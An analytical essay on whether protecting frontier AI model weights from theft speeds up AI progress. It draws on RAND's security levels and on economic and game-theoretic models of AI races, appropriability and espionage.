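# Does securing AI model weights speed up AI capabilities?

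## What weight security is and why it is thought to add little to AI capabilities

Weight security means protecting a trained AI model's weights, the numerical parameters it learns during training, from theft and unauthorised copying. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, modify it and remove its safeguards. Frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable, keep most of their weights secret. Many people who work on the risks of advanced AI want these weights better protected, and they tend to see this as one of the safety measures that do almost nothing to speed up AI capabilities.

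Critics doubt that securing model weights adds little to AI capabilities. They argue that building a model is more profitable if the company can prevent its theft, and that a company with strong security can cite it when asked to slow down. Defenders reply that theft gives dangerous capabilities to careless actors and shrinks the lead that a cautious developer might have used to proceed more carefully.

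### What a thief gets

Training a large language model means repeatedly adjusting billions of weights until the model predicts its training text well. The American research organisation RAND (2024), whose report on securing model weights supplies much of the field's vocabulary, cited computing costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Developers also need training data and the techniques their engineers have accumulated.

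A thief who has the finished file, a few terabytes of data, can skip all of that. According to RAND, the thief then needs only computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure of the computation that uses the weights. RAND put the cost of running the model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the file. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irretrievably: Meta's language model in 2023 and, less clearly, a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

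The weights file contains only a finished model, though. It doesn't include the algorithmic insights, meaning the methods and know-how behind the model, that would help build its successor, and these leak by other routes. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a cross-industry group working on the strongest level of protection, pointed out that such a secret may be a couple of lines of code, which makes it much harder to guard than the weights. RAND chose to focus on weights for a similar reason. Weights are bulky and few jobs require full read access to them, whereas an engineer can memorize an architecture and many colleagues need to know it.

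Weight security in this sense covers the weights and the systems that store and run them. It does not cover customers misusing a model through its normal interface or saboteurs tampering with training data. It also does not apply to open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights. Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a borderline case. RAND lists it among the ways to steal a model, although the distiller never accesses the weights.

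### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's team interviewed 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four categories are more or less ordinary hacking, and cover running unauthorised code, abusing existing credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it, for example through a forgotten and less secure copy. The other five are attacks specific to AI, access to isolated networks or tapped lines, physical entry, compromise of suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribes, extortion and planting a job candidate. Physical entry has the most vectors, with seven, ranging up to armed break-in and military takeover. Heavy spending on defences against one category does not make up for a gap in another.

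The attackers fall into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and each class can do everything the class below it can. The specialists estimated how feasible each attack vector was for each class on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated eight vectors as probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for state-level attackers, so a company that thinks only about criminals can overlook them. Each security level (SL) is the protection a system needs against the attacker class with the same number, so SL1 corresponds to OC1.

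| Level | What it should withstand | Some of what RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access control |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Interfaces that resist copying, two independent layers of security |
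| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights, eight layers |

RAND is less confident about SL5 than about the lower levels. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart the attackers it is meant to stop, but that someone could "plausibly" claim this for SL5, which RAND judged not yet possible in 2024. The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. By Thiergart's informal estimate, most frontier developers were between SL2 and SL3 in May 2025.

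Any claim about the side effects of "weight security" therefore needs to specify the level of security. Multifactor login and an isolated vault both protect weights, but there is no reason to expect them to have the same effect on research.

### Capability externalities and the order in which technologies arrive

Safety work might speed up AI by also improving models' general capabilities, such as accuracy and reasoning on typical tasks. When researchers improve a model on a safety metric, these capabilities may stay the same or rise too. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) call such a rise a capabilities externality. For example, a model can become more truthful by becoming more accurate, which raises its general capabilities, or by becoming more honest about what it already represents as true, which mostly does not. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to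 report both the safety metric and a proxy for general capability, such as accuracy on a standard image-recognition test.

Securing a model's weights doesn't change them, so there is no model C, and the externality under this definition is always zero. The critics and defenders must be arguing about something broader, so this section defines a *capability externality* as any effect of safety-motivated work on how fast AI capabilities advance, whether or not that effect was intended. The effect can come through budgets, rivals and regulators as well as through the model, and it can be negative.

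Hendrycks and Mazeika briefly discuss one of these wider effects. Some people object that safety work creates a false perception of safety, which leads companies to deploy models earlier. They reply that many companies at the time had no credible safety effort that could make them complacent, but that the field should guard against the problem later.

A second idea, differential technology development, concerns the timing of technologies. The original version of *Differential technology development* (2022) described it as a principle that calls for "leveraging risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing". Governments and funders would delay technologies that increase a risk and bring forward those that defend against the risk, make its source safer or replace that source, much as climate policy has favoured low-emission energy. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues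 later revised the abstract and now offer the idea more modestly, as one lens among several for governing innovation. They also attach two conditions, that someone can foresee what a technology will do and that someone can change when it arrives. *Differential technology development preprint on the concept* credits the older, underlying concept to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

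A measure can meet one of these two standards and fail the other. It might speed AI up somewhat and still be good differential development, if it brings the defence forward more than the danger, or it might have no capability externality and be useless as a defence. Weight security is an unusual case because it is a defensive technology whose purpose is to delay other people's access to a risky one. Showing that it barely advances frontier capabilities would answer the question about capabilities but leave open whether it is worth doing.

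### Why the benchmark test does not help

For most safety research there is now an empirical check. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, collected the scores of dozens of language models on standard capability benchmarks and arranged them in a matrix $B$, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They standardised the columns and extracted the first principal component, $PC_1$, the single direction along which the models differ most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models. Each model's capability score is its position along that direction:

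$$\text{Capabilities Score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

Ren and colleagues then computed the rank correlation, across models, between this capability score and the score on a given safety benchmark. A high correlation suggests that the "safety" benchmark mostly measures how capable a model is. They count anything under 40% as low. MT-Bench, which tests how well a model's answers suit human preferences, had a correlation of 78.7%, higher than the 67.5% average correlation between capability benchmarks.

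This procedure cannot be applied to weight security, because securing a model's weights does not give the model a score. A copy on an unlocked laptop and a copy in an SL4 data centre will perform identically on every benchmark. Scoring each model by its developer's security level would not solve the problem, because rich developers can afford both better models and better security, so a high correlation would appear even if security had no effect on capabilities. More fundamentally, the test compares existing models, while the critics' argument is about which models companies choose to build, and when.

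Ren and colleagues observe that improvements in performance and security are easier to tell apart in ordinary computer systems than capabilities and safety are in AI. This engineering point supports the common view that securing weights does little to advance capabilities. Their main finding, however, was that it is hard to predict which safety benchmarks will be independent of capabilities, and that plausible verbal arguments pointed both ways. That is a reason for caution about the common view, because the case for it has so far been a verbal argument.

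### Who holds the common view, and on what grounds

People who act on this view are easier to find than people who state it. In an early text, *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (2019; GCR stands for global catastrophic risk), Zabel and Muehlhauser predicted that leading AI projects would attract increasingly sophisticated attacks and urged readers to consider security careers. Ladish, who worked on security at the AI company Anthropic, and Heim, who worked on AI governance, argued in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (2022) that keeping advanced attackers out would make it harder for incautious actors to build very powerful AI and would reduce the competitive pressure on those developing it. Their post makes no claim about capability spillovers in either direction. But its claim about competitive pressure goes further than saying that security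 adds "near zero" to capabilities, since a developer under less pressure would presumably go slower.

Career and funding guides reflect this view mostly by what they leave out. *Anonymous advice*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, collects expert opinions on whether people drawn to technical safety research should take jobs that advance capabilities, because many routes into that research involve such work. 80,000 Hours' *AI security*, a 2026 guide to security careers, has a section on downsides that mentions the youth of the field, thin management and the chance that nobody will use what you build, but not the risk of advancing capabilities.

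Chaver, in *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, gives the view of a staff member at Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. Chaver concedes that security may worsen some other risks, and names concentration of power and a pre-emptive strike, but not faster AI progress. Jordan, in *Peter Jordan's quick takes*, describes a "consensus view" that stronger security at leading labs would be good, then questions it. That consensus is about whether security is good overall, so someone could share it and still expect sizeable effects on capabilities.

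The reasons for thinking that weight security adds little to capabilities have to be pieced together. The most obvious is that security work involves almost no model training. RAND's benchmark for SL2 does include adversarial training, in which developers train a model on hostile inputs so that it resists them, but most of the rest is guards, keys and audits.

Security teams also publish little that a rival could use to build a better model. In research on human preferences, by contrast, teaching a model to satisfy user preferences over tasks such as summarising and writing code can amount to making it more capable, according to Hendrycks and Mazeika. A security team has strong reasons to keep its designs private, and RAND's SL4 calls for treating details of the weight security system as sensitive. This argument is weaker for outside organisations. Chaver wants more of them, including nonprofits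 that develop security technology for public use.

Hiring for security may also draw few people away from AI research. 80,000 Hours tells security professionals that most roles need little or no prior knowledge of AI. A career table on the blog Cold Takes suggests that newcomers to information security start in junior jobs that are probably outside AI. In *We need non-cybersecurity people too*, an adviser reports regularly telling security and IT specialists to consider staying in their field instead of retraining as machine learning researchers. If these people would otherwise have worked at a bank, hiring them neither takes from AI research nor adds to it. The argument is less convincing at higher levels. Chaver names experience with the infrastructure, systems and hardware of machine learning as a main bottleneck, and someone who can build a secure training cluster can probably build a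 fast one. Moving that person onto security would slow capabilities a little, at least until some of the security work proved useful for training.

Surveys do not settle whether weight security speeds up AI capabilities, because they cover other questions. In *Expert Survey* (2025), 53 specialists rated research directions in AI reliability and security for importance and tractability. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts ranked areas of security by importance and by cost-effectiveness. Confidential computing, which uses hardware to shield weights and data while a chip is processing them, ranked fourth for importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights ranked eighth. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for a company that sells security services to AI labs. GovAI's *New Survey* measured agreement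 with safety practices at AI companies, and no respondent objected to sharing security information across the industry. The results of Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* are available only on request.

No published result quantifies or even ranks the capability externality of weight security. The closest thing to a ranking of research areas by externality is a post that Hendrycks co-wrote in the series *Pragmatic AI Safety*, which includes a "Capabilities Externalities Analysis" for each area. The post covers only problems suited to empirical machine learning research, and guarding a data centre hardly fits that description.

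### Five ways weight security could change the pace

To check the claim that weight security has a "near zero" effect on AI capabilities, we need to know whose capabilities it refers to. Better security could affect them in at least five ways, with some increasing them and others reducing them.

*Reusable technology.* Engineers working to protect weights may build technology that also helps to train or run models. For example, Thiergart lists a radically simpler training stack among the open problems on the way to SL5, and a simpler stack might also be faster. The secured developer would benefit first, and others would benefit if the technology were sold. This route can only speed up capabilities, and its effect is close to zero if the products of security work have no use outside security.

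*Incentive to race.* Sources disagree about whether security strengthens or weakens the incentive to race. Security raises the share of a model's value that its developer can keep from imitators and thieves, which economists call appropriability, and this should make the developer more willing to invest. Jordan starts from a world in which anyone can steal any newly trained model, and is then puzzled that investors put $40 billion into OpenAI when security is already so weak. Ladish and Heim expect the opposite effect, because a leader who does not fear theft has less need to hurry. A rival government that can no longer steal a model might fund its own programme or give up. The effect through this route would be near zero only if investment and the pace of development stayed roughly the same when the risk of theft changed.

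Several developers have voluntary policies that require stronger security for more capable models. A company that reaches the required level may then build or deploy a model that it would otherwise have held back. Governments could also link security to scaling. Thiergart suggests that policymakers might reward high security with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations, both of which would help a developer add computing power. Meeting a security requirement speeds up a developer only if the requirement would otherwise have stopped it.

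Weight security slows diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first developer to others by any route. It prevents theft or makes it harder, which reduces the capabilities of thieves and of anyone they would have supplied. It also lengthens the leader's lead time, the time a rival would need to match its current model. The size of these effects depends on how much theft there would have been and how quickly rivals could match the model through distillation, hiring or their own research.

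*Slower research inside the secured lab.* Security measures hinder the researchers who work under them, so the secured developer's own capabilities arrive later. RAND expects SL4 to require significantly more sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it, and some of its specialists wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. Thiergart thinks that the strict compartments of secret government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity by a prohibitive amount. Good interfaces that let researchers use the weights without being able to copy them could reduce this loss.

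For the developer that installs the security, the effects combine roughly as

$$E = T + R + P - S$$

where $T$ is the gain from reusable technology, $R$ the change in the incentive to race (positive or negative), $P$ the effect of permission to scale and $S$ the loss from slower research. A sensible unit is time: how many weeks earlier or later the frontier reaches a given capability than it would have without the security. Slower diffusion does not appear in the sum because it acts on everybody else, although it feeds back into $R$ when rivals respond.

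$E$ can be near zero because every term is small, as the common view seems to assume, or because some terms are large but cancel. They would cancel if, for example, a developer lost months to SL5 procedures but was then allowed to train a model it would otherwise have postponed. When large terms cancel, a change to the company's scaling policy or a better interface for its researchers could turn a harmless measure into one that speeds AI up.

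## What formal models say about theft and the incentive to race

The most direct argument that weight security speeds AI up concerns $R$, the change in the incentive to race. Suppose two states are competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. If the loser can steal the winner's weights, both states will soon have AGI, so winning is worth less and losing is less bad. When one state improves its security, winning becomes worth more to that state and losing becomes worse for its rival, which gives both a reason to hurry.

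Jordan's *Hot Take* compares two extremes of security. With no security, training a model brings neither profit nor military advantage, so AGI arrives only if some rich group wants everyone to have it and pays for it as philanthropy. If theft is impossible, whoever builds AGI first could dominate everyone else, so the incentive to invest is huge. Jordan suspects that each increase in security between these extremes makes racing more attractive. The argument leaves misuse aside, and Jordan grants that people who mainly worry about misuse have a much stronger case for security.

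Economists use the term appropriability for how much of an invention's value the inventor can keep. Kenneth Arrow argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that a free market underinvests in invention, partly because inventors cannot keep the full value of what they discover. On that reasoning, theft weakens the incentive to invest in AI research, and security strengthens it. Michael Spence argued in *Cost Reduction, Competition, and Industry Performance* (1984) that spillovers, meaning knowledge that leaks from one firm to its rivals, weaken each firm's incentive to do research but also let an industry reach a given result with less research, since firms repeat less of each other's work. So theft could reduce spending on AI without slowing progress as much as the drop in spending suggests. This offset matters for the frontier only if thieves build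 on the models they steal, since merely running a stolen model does not advance the frontier.

Some models include a rival who can spy. Chen, Jungbauer and Lemus (2022), in *Eavesdropping and Innovation*, describe a firm that doesn't know whether a breakthrough is feasible and experiments until it becomes too pessimistic to continue. If it expects a rival to spy on it, it gives up sooner, which makes a breakthrough less likely and so gives the rival less reason to spy. This is the mechanism the critics describe, but Chen and colleagues also find that stronger protection for the final product, such as better patents, can reduce innovation by making the firm stop earlier. A more valuable product is presumably also more tempting to steal. Unlike a patent, weight security makes spying itself harder, but Grabiszewski and Minor (2019), in *Economic Espionage*, find that more counterespionage can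 either raise domestic research and reduce theft or do the reverse.

### A worked example

The following example is stylised, and its numbers are invented. States A and B race to build AGI. Sole possession is worth $V$ to the winner, and a rival's sole possession costs the loser $L$. If both have it, each gets $v$. The loser tries to steal the winner's weights and succeeds with probability $q$. A state's stake in winning is the difference between its expected payoff if it wins and if it loses:

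$$[(1-q)V + qv] - [qv - (1-q)L] = (1-q)(V+L)$$

The value of shared possession cancels out of the stake because each state is equally likely to end up sharing whether it wins or loses. With $V = L = 100$, security that cuts the chance of successful theft from 80% to 20% quadruples the stake, from 40 to 160.

To estimate the effect on speed, we need to assume how spending responds to the stake. In a standard textbook contest, where each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, each side spends a quarter of its stake. Spending would then rise from 10 to 40 on each side. Real projects run into shortages of chips, electricity and skilled people, so four times the money would buy much less than four times the speed.

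Now suppose that $v = 20$ and only A secures its weights, so that theft from A succeeds 20% of the time and theft from B still succeeds 80% of the time. A's stake rises from 40 to 88, and B's rises from 40 to 112 even though B's own security hasn't changed. A's stake rises by $0.6(V - v) = 48$ because A is more likely to keep AGI to itself if it wins. B's rises by $0.6(L + v) = 72$ because B is less likely to get a copy if it loses. In the textbook contest, A now spends about 22 and B about 28. So if better security at American labs would make those labs race, it could make foreign labs race too.

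So far, the only reason to build AGI in the model is to have it when a rival doesn't. But companies also build AI to sell it, and a foreign intelligence service with a stolen copy can't easily take over their customers. If we add 1,000 of commercial value that this kind of theft doesn't affect, the symmetric change in security raises the stake by about 12%, from 1,040 to 1,160, instead of fourfold. This may also mostly answer Jordan's puzzle about OpenAI's investors. They were buying a share of future sales, which espionage threatens less than it threatens a military lead.

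The argument is therefore strongest for a government project pursued purely for strategic advantage, or for a company whose likely thieves would sell to the same customers. It also depends on security changing $q$ a lot. Moving from SL1 to SL2 does little to stop a leading intelligence agency, so it should barely change how two great powers race. Rivals can also catch up through distillation, hiring and independent research. If these give the loser a 60% chance of matching the winner anyway, only 40% of the original effect remains. With the commercial value included, the stake then rises from 1,016 to 1,064, which is less than 5%.

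### Races in which speed costs safety

Appropriability is about how much people invest, but most formal models of AI races hold investment fixed and study how much safety the competitors give up to go faster. The best known is in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, $c - s$, builds the first AI. With probability $s$ the AI works, which is worth 1 to the winner. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A loser gets $1 - e$ if the winner's AI works, where $e$ is the teams' *enmity*. At $e = 0$ the teams don't mind who wins, and at $e = 1$ a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

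Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice, under each of three assumptions about what the teams know. In each case, safety cannot exceed 1.

- If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team chooses $s = \mu/(en)$.
- If each team knows only its own capability $x$, it chooses $s = x/(en - e + 1)$, so weak teams take the most risk.
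- If everyone knows everything, the leader chooses $s = \Delta/e$, where $\Delta$ is its lead over the second team. Close races are the dangerous ones.

Risk rises with enmity in all three cases. It falls as $\mu$ grows, because cutting corners then matters less compared with skill. Surprisingly, information can increase the risk, and teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. Whether teams are safer knowing only their own capability or everyone's depends on $\mu$ and $e$.

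There is no theft in this model, but a later extension contains almost the right piece. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, let the winner pledge part of its prize to good causes. Sharing narrows the gap between winning and losing, which reduces the enmity that matters for the teams' decisions, and they choose more safety. Theft is sharing without consent. If the winner's weights leak with probability $q$, and shared possession is worth $w$ to each team, the same algebra gives an effective enmity of

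$$e' = \frac{1-q}{(1-q) + qw}\,e$$

Take two teams with $e = 1$, $w = 0.5$ and $\mu = 0.5$. Cutting the chance of theft from 80% to 20% raises effective enmity from 0.33 to 0.89. Putting those values into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues gives these risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | Theft succeeds 80% of the time | Theft succeeds 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 72% |
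| Only their own | 75% | 82% |
| Everyone's | 52% | 81% |

In every row, better weight security raises enmity and therefore risk. It also raises pace, because a team in this model goes faster only by giving up safety. The absolute values mean little because the inputs are arbitrary.

Security could also move a race from the bottom row to the middle one, because spies who can't get near the weights may learn less about how good a rival's model is. With well-protected weights, that shift makes almost no difference here. Security can't move a race to the top row, which requires developers not to know their own capabilities.

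### Luck, secrecy and the loser's own deployment

In the model above the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck. Two states have performance levels $k_i$ and $k_j$, each equal to capability minus safety, and state $i$ wins with probability

$$\frac{e^{mk_i}}{e^{mk_i} + e^{mk_j}}$$

where $e$ is now the base of natural logarithms. The parameter $m$ is *decisiveness*. When it is low, a weaker state may win by luck, and cutting corners buys little. When it is high, a small lead settles the race. More decisive races are usually more dangerous.

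Weight security would affect several parts of this model, and not all of the effects go in the same direction. The clearest effect is on enmity ($\eta$), which covers both how hostile the states are and how much the loser forfeits. If the loser can't expect to steal a copy, it forfeits more, so $\eta$ rises and the states choose less safety, or at least no more.

Whether public knowledge of capabilities makes a race more dangerous depends on decisiveness. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that full public knowledge also describes a world where espionage makes secrets impossible to keep. In their simulation with $\mu = 1.44$ and $\eta = 0.9$, that world is more dangerous than one of private knowledge only when decisiveness, $m$, is above about 6. Below that, openness helps, because states that can see they are far apart compete less. They expect decisiveness to rise as a technology matures and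 its builders learn what works. So if weight security also hides how capable a state's AI is, the secrecy would increase the danger early in a race and reduce it near the end. They illustrate the harm from secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. American planners believed the Soviet Union was far ahead and rushed to build intercontinental missiles. By 1961, when they learned otherwise, the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4.

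An extension of the model supports the defenders. In it, risk depends on the loser's safety choices as well as the winner's, with a weight $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1 on the winner's. The more the loser's choices count, the higher the risk, because each state then gets less of the benefit of its own caution. A thief running stolen model weights is a loser whose safety choices matter, so stopping the theft moves $\gamma$ back towards 1 and reduces the risk. Higher $\eta$ and higher $\gamma$ therefore have opposite effects on risk in the same model, and the relative size of these effects is unknown. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave spying itself to future work.

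### Whether rivals can hold back

Better security could lead competitors to race harder. It could also cause the collapse of an agreement to go slowly that theft had been helping to sustain.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, present the view they oppose as a prisoner's dilemma. Two powers get 3 each if both hold back and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, so racing is better whatever the other side does. Theft can be added to this matrix by supposing that a lone racer's model is stolen with probability $q$, and that both sides then get 2. The lone racer now expects $4 - 2q$, which beats 3 only if $q$ is below one half. If theft is more likely than that, neither side gains by breaking a joint pause. Security that lowered $q$ below one half would bring the dilemma back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that only the order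 of their payoffs matters, so one half is arbitrary, but there is some threshold whenever sharing AGI is worth less than mutual restraint. They also doubt that the winner of a race could dominate the others, and if they are right, the winner has less to protect from theft.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models the same problem over time. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pause) and 1 (race), while safety research advances at a fixed rate $g$ between 0 and 1. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate $\alpha$ and falls with its rival's at a smaller rate $\beta$. The outcome depends on the *effective hazard*, a measure of how dangerous an all-out race would be. If it is below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, the firms can't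 sustain pacing (developing no faster than safety allows). Between that value and $(1-g)\alpha$, either racing or pacing can be an equilibrium. Above $(1-g)\alpha$, pacing is still an equilibrium but all-out racing no longer is.

With $g = 0.5$, $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Weight security plausibly raises $\alpha$, because a firm keeps more of the profit from its own progress. At $\alpha = 2.4$ the cutoffs rise to 0.7 and 1.2, so a hazard of 0.6 can no longer support pacing. But security may also raise $\beta$, because a firm loses more from a rival's lead when it can't copy the rival's model. With $\alpha$ back at 2, raising $\beta$ to 1.5 reduces the lower cutoff to 0.25, because an all-out race leaves both firms with less profit, which makes restraint more attractive by comparison.

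Fudenberg and Koh also consider a delay $L$ between building a model internally and revealing it publicly. During the delay, a firm can race unseen and build a lead of $L(1-g)$ before its rival reacts. At intermediate hazards, pacing is sustainable only if the delay is short enough. Weight security need not lengthen the delay, because a company can lock up its weights and still let outside evaluators report how capable its internal models are, which is the kind of transparency Fudenberg and Koh recommend. Security that relies on hiding those capabilities from outsiders would make pacing harder.

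A leader might also persuade its rival to stay out of the race by sharing knowledge. *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, models this with two states that accumulate AI discoveries, any of which may turn out to be transformative AI. The first state to reach it gains a benefit in every later period, and the other suffers a loss. Research also causes accidents that hurt both. The leader can share its older discoveries if the laggard stops researching, much as nuclear powers offered civilian technology under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

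In one of their computed cases, the bargain works only when the laggard is two discoveries behind. When the gap is one, the laggard would rather try to overtake, and when it is three or more, the leader feels safe enough to stop sharing. If the penalty for losing falls from 4 to 1, the bargain fails at every gap because the leader no longer fears a race enough to share to avoid it. The higher stakes that critics of weight security fear can therefore help rivals agree.

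Security also lets the gap between leader and laggard grow, because theft transfers knowledge from the leader to the laggard. If ordinary AI advances bring only small benefits, a laggard who falls far enough behind gives up, and the race ends. If they bring large benefits, the laggard keeps researching however far behind it is, and a wide gap removes the leader's reason to offer a deal. A technology that already earns a lot of money looks more like the second case. But security can also help make a deal possible, because a leader has nothing to trade if anyone can steal its knowledge.

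The effect of security therefore depends on how laggards behave. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Theft is one way to catch up, so security reduces risk in that case. Between bitter rivals, security may instead raise risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a 2021 model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap raises risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that human participants were more inclined to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and that they also reacted to their opponent's last move. Governments may behave differently from participants in an experiment, but the result is evidence against assuming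 that a laggard unable to steal the leader's weights will simply accept second place.

### Does security entrench a few developers?

Critics also argue that weight security favours a few large, closed companies, because much of the cost is fixed. An isolated network with guards costs roughly the same for a lab with a thousand customers as for one with a hundred million. If regulators or big customers insist on a high security level, small labs may never enter the market, and a developer that publishes its weights cannot comply. The remaining companies then earn more and can spend the extra money on larger models.

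The textbook contest model gives a rough test, again with invented numbers. If $n$ equal firms compete for a prize $S$, each is left with $S/n^2$ after its spending on the race, and firms keep entering as long as that covers the fixed cost of entry. With a prize of 1,000 and a fixed cost of 10, ten firms enter and together spend 900 on racing. If security raises the fixed cost to 40, only five enter, but they still spend 800. If it also makes the prize 12% more valuable, the five firms spend 896, nearly as much as the ten did.

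Spending per firm, however, has risen from 90 to 179. The frontier depends on what the best lab can do, and large training runs favor concentrated spending, so five big labs could push it further than ten smaller ones with the same total budget. Total industry spending does not capture this effect, which is the version of the entrenchment argument that bears on capabilities.

Defenders of weight security can reply that a few well-protected leaders might race less. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, give this reply some formal support. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting a fixed pool among more firms shifts it towards speed. Consolidation can therefore make society better off. But they also find that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. Weight security might both reduce the number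 of firms and enrich the ones that remain, and a result that holds the pool fixed covers only the first effect.

The model of Armstrong and colleagues can combine both changes, going from five poorly protected teams (theft succeeds 80% of the time) to two well-protected ones (20%) while keeping the other values from the table. If nobody knows any team's capability, the risk of disaster rises from 70% to 72%. If each team knows only its own, the risk stays at 82%. If everyone knows every team's capability, it rises from 75% to 81%. The benefit of having fewer teams is therefore roughly equal to the harm of a bigger prize, or slightly smaller.

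Arrow's 1962 paper argues that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer would, because part of the new profit replaces profit it already had. This is another reason to expect protected incumbents to slow down. A lab with no serious challengers might sell last year's model for longer, though this is less plausible while two or three leaders compete closely. Entrenchment is a serious objection to weight security for anyone worried about concentrated power, but it is a weak reason to expect AI to advance faster.

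### What the models leave out

The race models by Armstrong, Emery-Xu and their colleagues hold budgets fixed, whereas the appropriability argument is about budgets. Neither covers a developer that, because its weights are secure, both raises more money and spends less of it on safety, which would be the worst case from the critics' point of view. The race models also omit the research time a lab loses to its own security procedures.

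The worked example also leaves out time, treating theft as a single event at the end of the race. In practice, thieves take whatever model exists at the time, and its value falls when the leader releases the next one. A single theft might therefore matter for only a few months, while repeated thefts would keep a laggard close throughout the race.

The pressure to race also has sources that security doesn't affect. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits this pressure into the developer's impatience, the risk its haste imposes on others, and competition with rivals. It estimates each for a calibrated period of rapid AI progress. Theft mainly affects competition. A developer with perfectly secure weights and no competitors could still hurry because it wants the benefits soon.

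Decision-makers act on their own estimate of the chance of theft, which may be wrong. Even RAND's specialists disagreed about the strongest attackers, so a government has little basis for an accurate estimate. A government that wrongly believes its weights are secure will race as hard as the stake formula implies and then lose them anyway, while one that overestimates the risk may hold back needlessly.

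The rivals in these models can only race or refrain, but real rivals can also attack. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a dilemma for an American project to build superintelligence: if espionage works, adversaries may keep pace, and if it doesn't, the project may provoke military intervention. In the worked example, better security at A raised B's stake to 112, and B could spend some of that on sabotaging A's data centres instead of on its own research. That would slow AI down but start a conflict between great powers.

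## What worked scenarios and simulation games say about lead time and secrecy

Theft affects the value of winning a race, how far apart the competitors are, and what they know about each other. A rival that steals a frontier model moves closer to the leader and learns how good the leader's model is. Security that prevents theft therefore gives the leader more time, which might let it slow down, but it also keeps the rival uncertain about the leader's model, which might make the rival speed up. People who work on AI safety have explored these two effects mostly through invented scenarios and role-playing games.

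### Fear of a hidden lead

Some AI safety researchers are unsure whether securing model weights makes a race better or worse. They worry that a government that suspects its rival has a decisive model, but can't steal the model to check, may assume the worst and speed up its own AI development. On this view, the safest arrangement might be one in which the major powers can all access each other's models.

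The usual analogy is with nuclear arsenals. Suppose two states are equally strong, but each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is far ahead. If falling far behind would be a disaster, each builds more weapons as insurance. Each then sees the other building, becomes more worried and builds more. This can happen even if neither state wanted to escalate and their estimates of each other's strength were right on average. They could both stop if they could count each other's warheads.

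The speed of this spiral depends on how uncertain each side is about the other's programme. If each can estimate the other's programme only to within 30%, and insists on matching the top of that range, every round would multiply both programmes by 1.3, and they would nearly triple in four rounds. If inspections cut the error to 5%, the programmes would grow by only about 22% over four rounds.

AI models differ from warheads in three ways that weaken the analogy. A state that steals a rival's model to see how good it is also gains the use of that model, whereas it can count a rival's warheads without acquiring any. A model that can do AI research speeds up work on its successor, while warheads are little help in building more warheads. A state with several thousand warheads gains almost nothing from another thousand, so it can stop building them at little risk, but a state that stole a research-capable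 model and left it idle might fall behind a rival that used its own copy.

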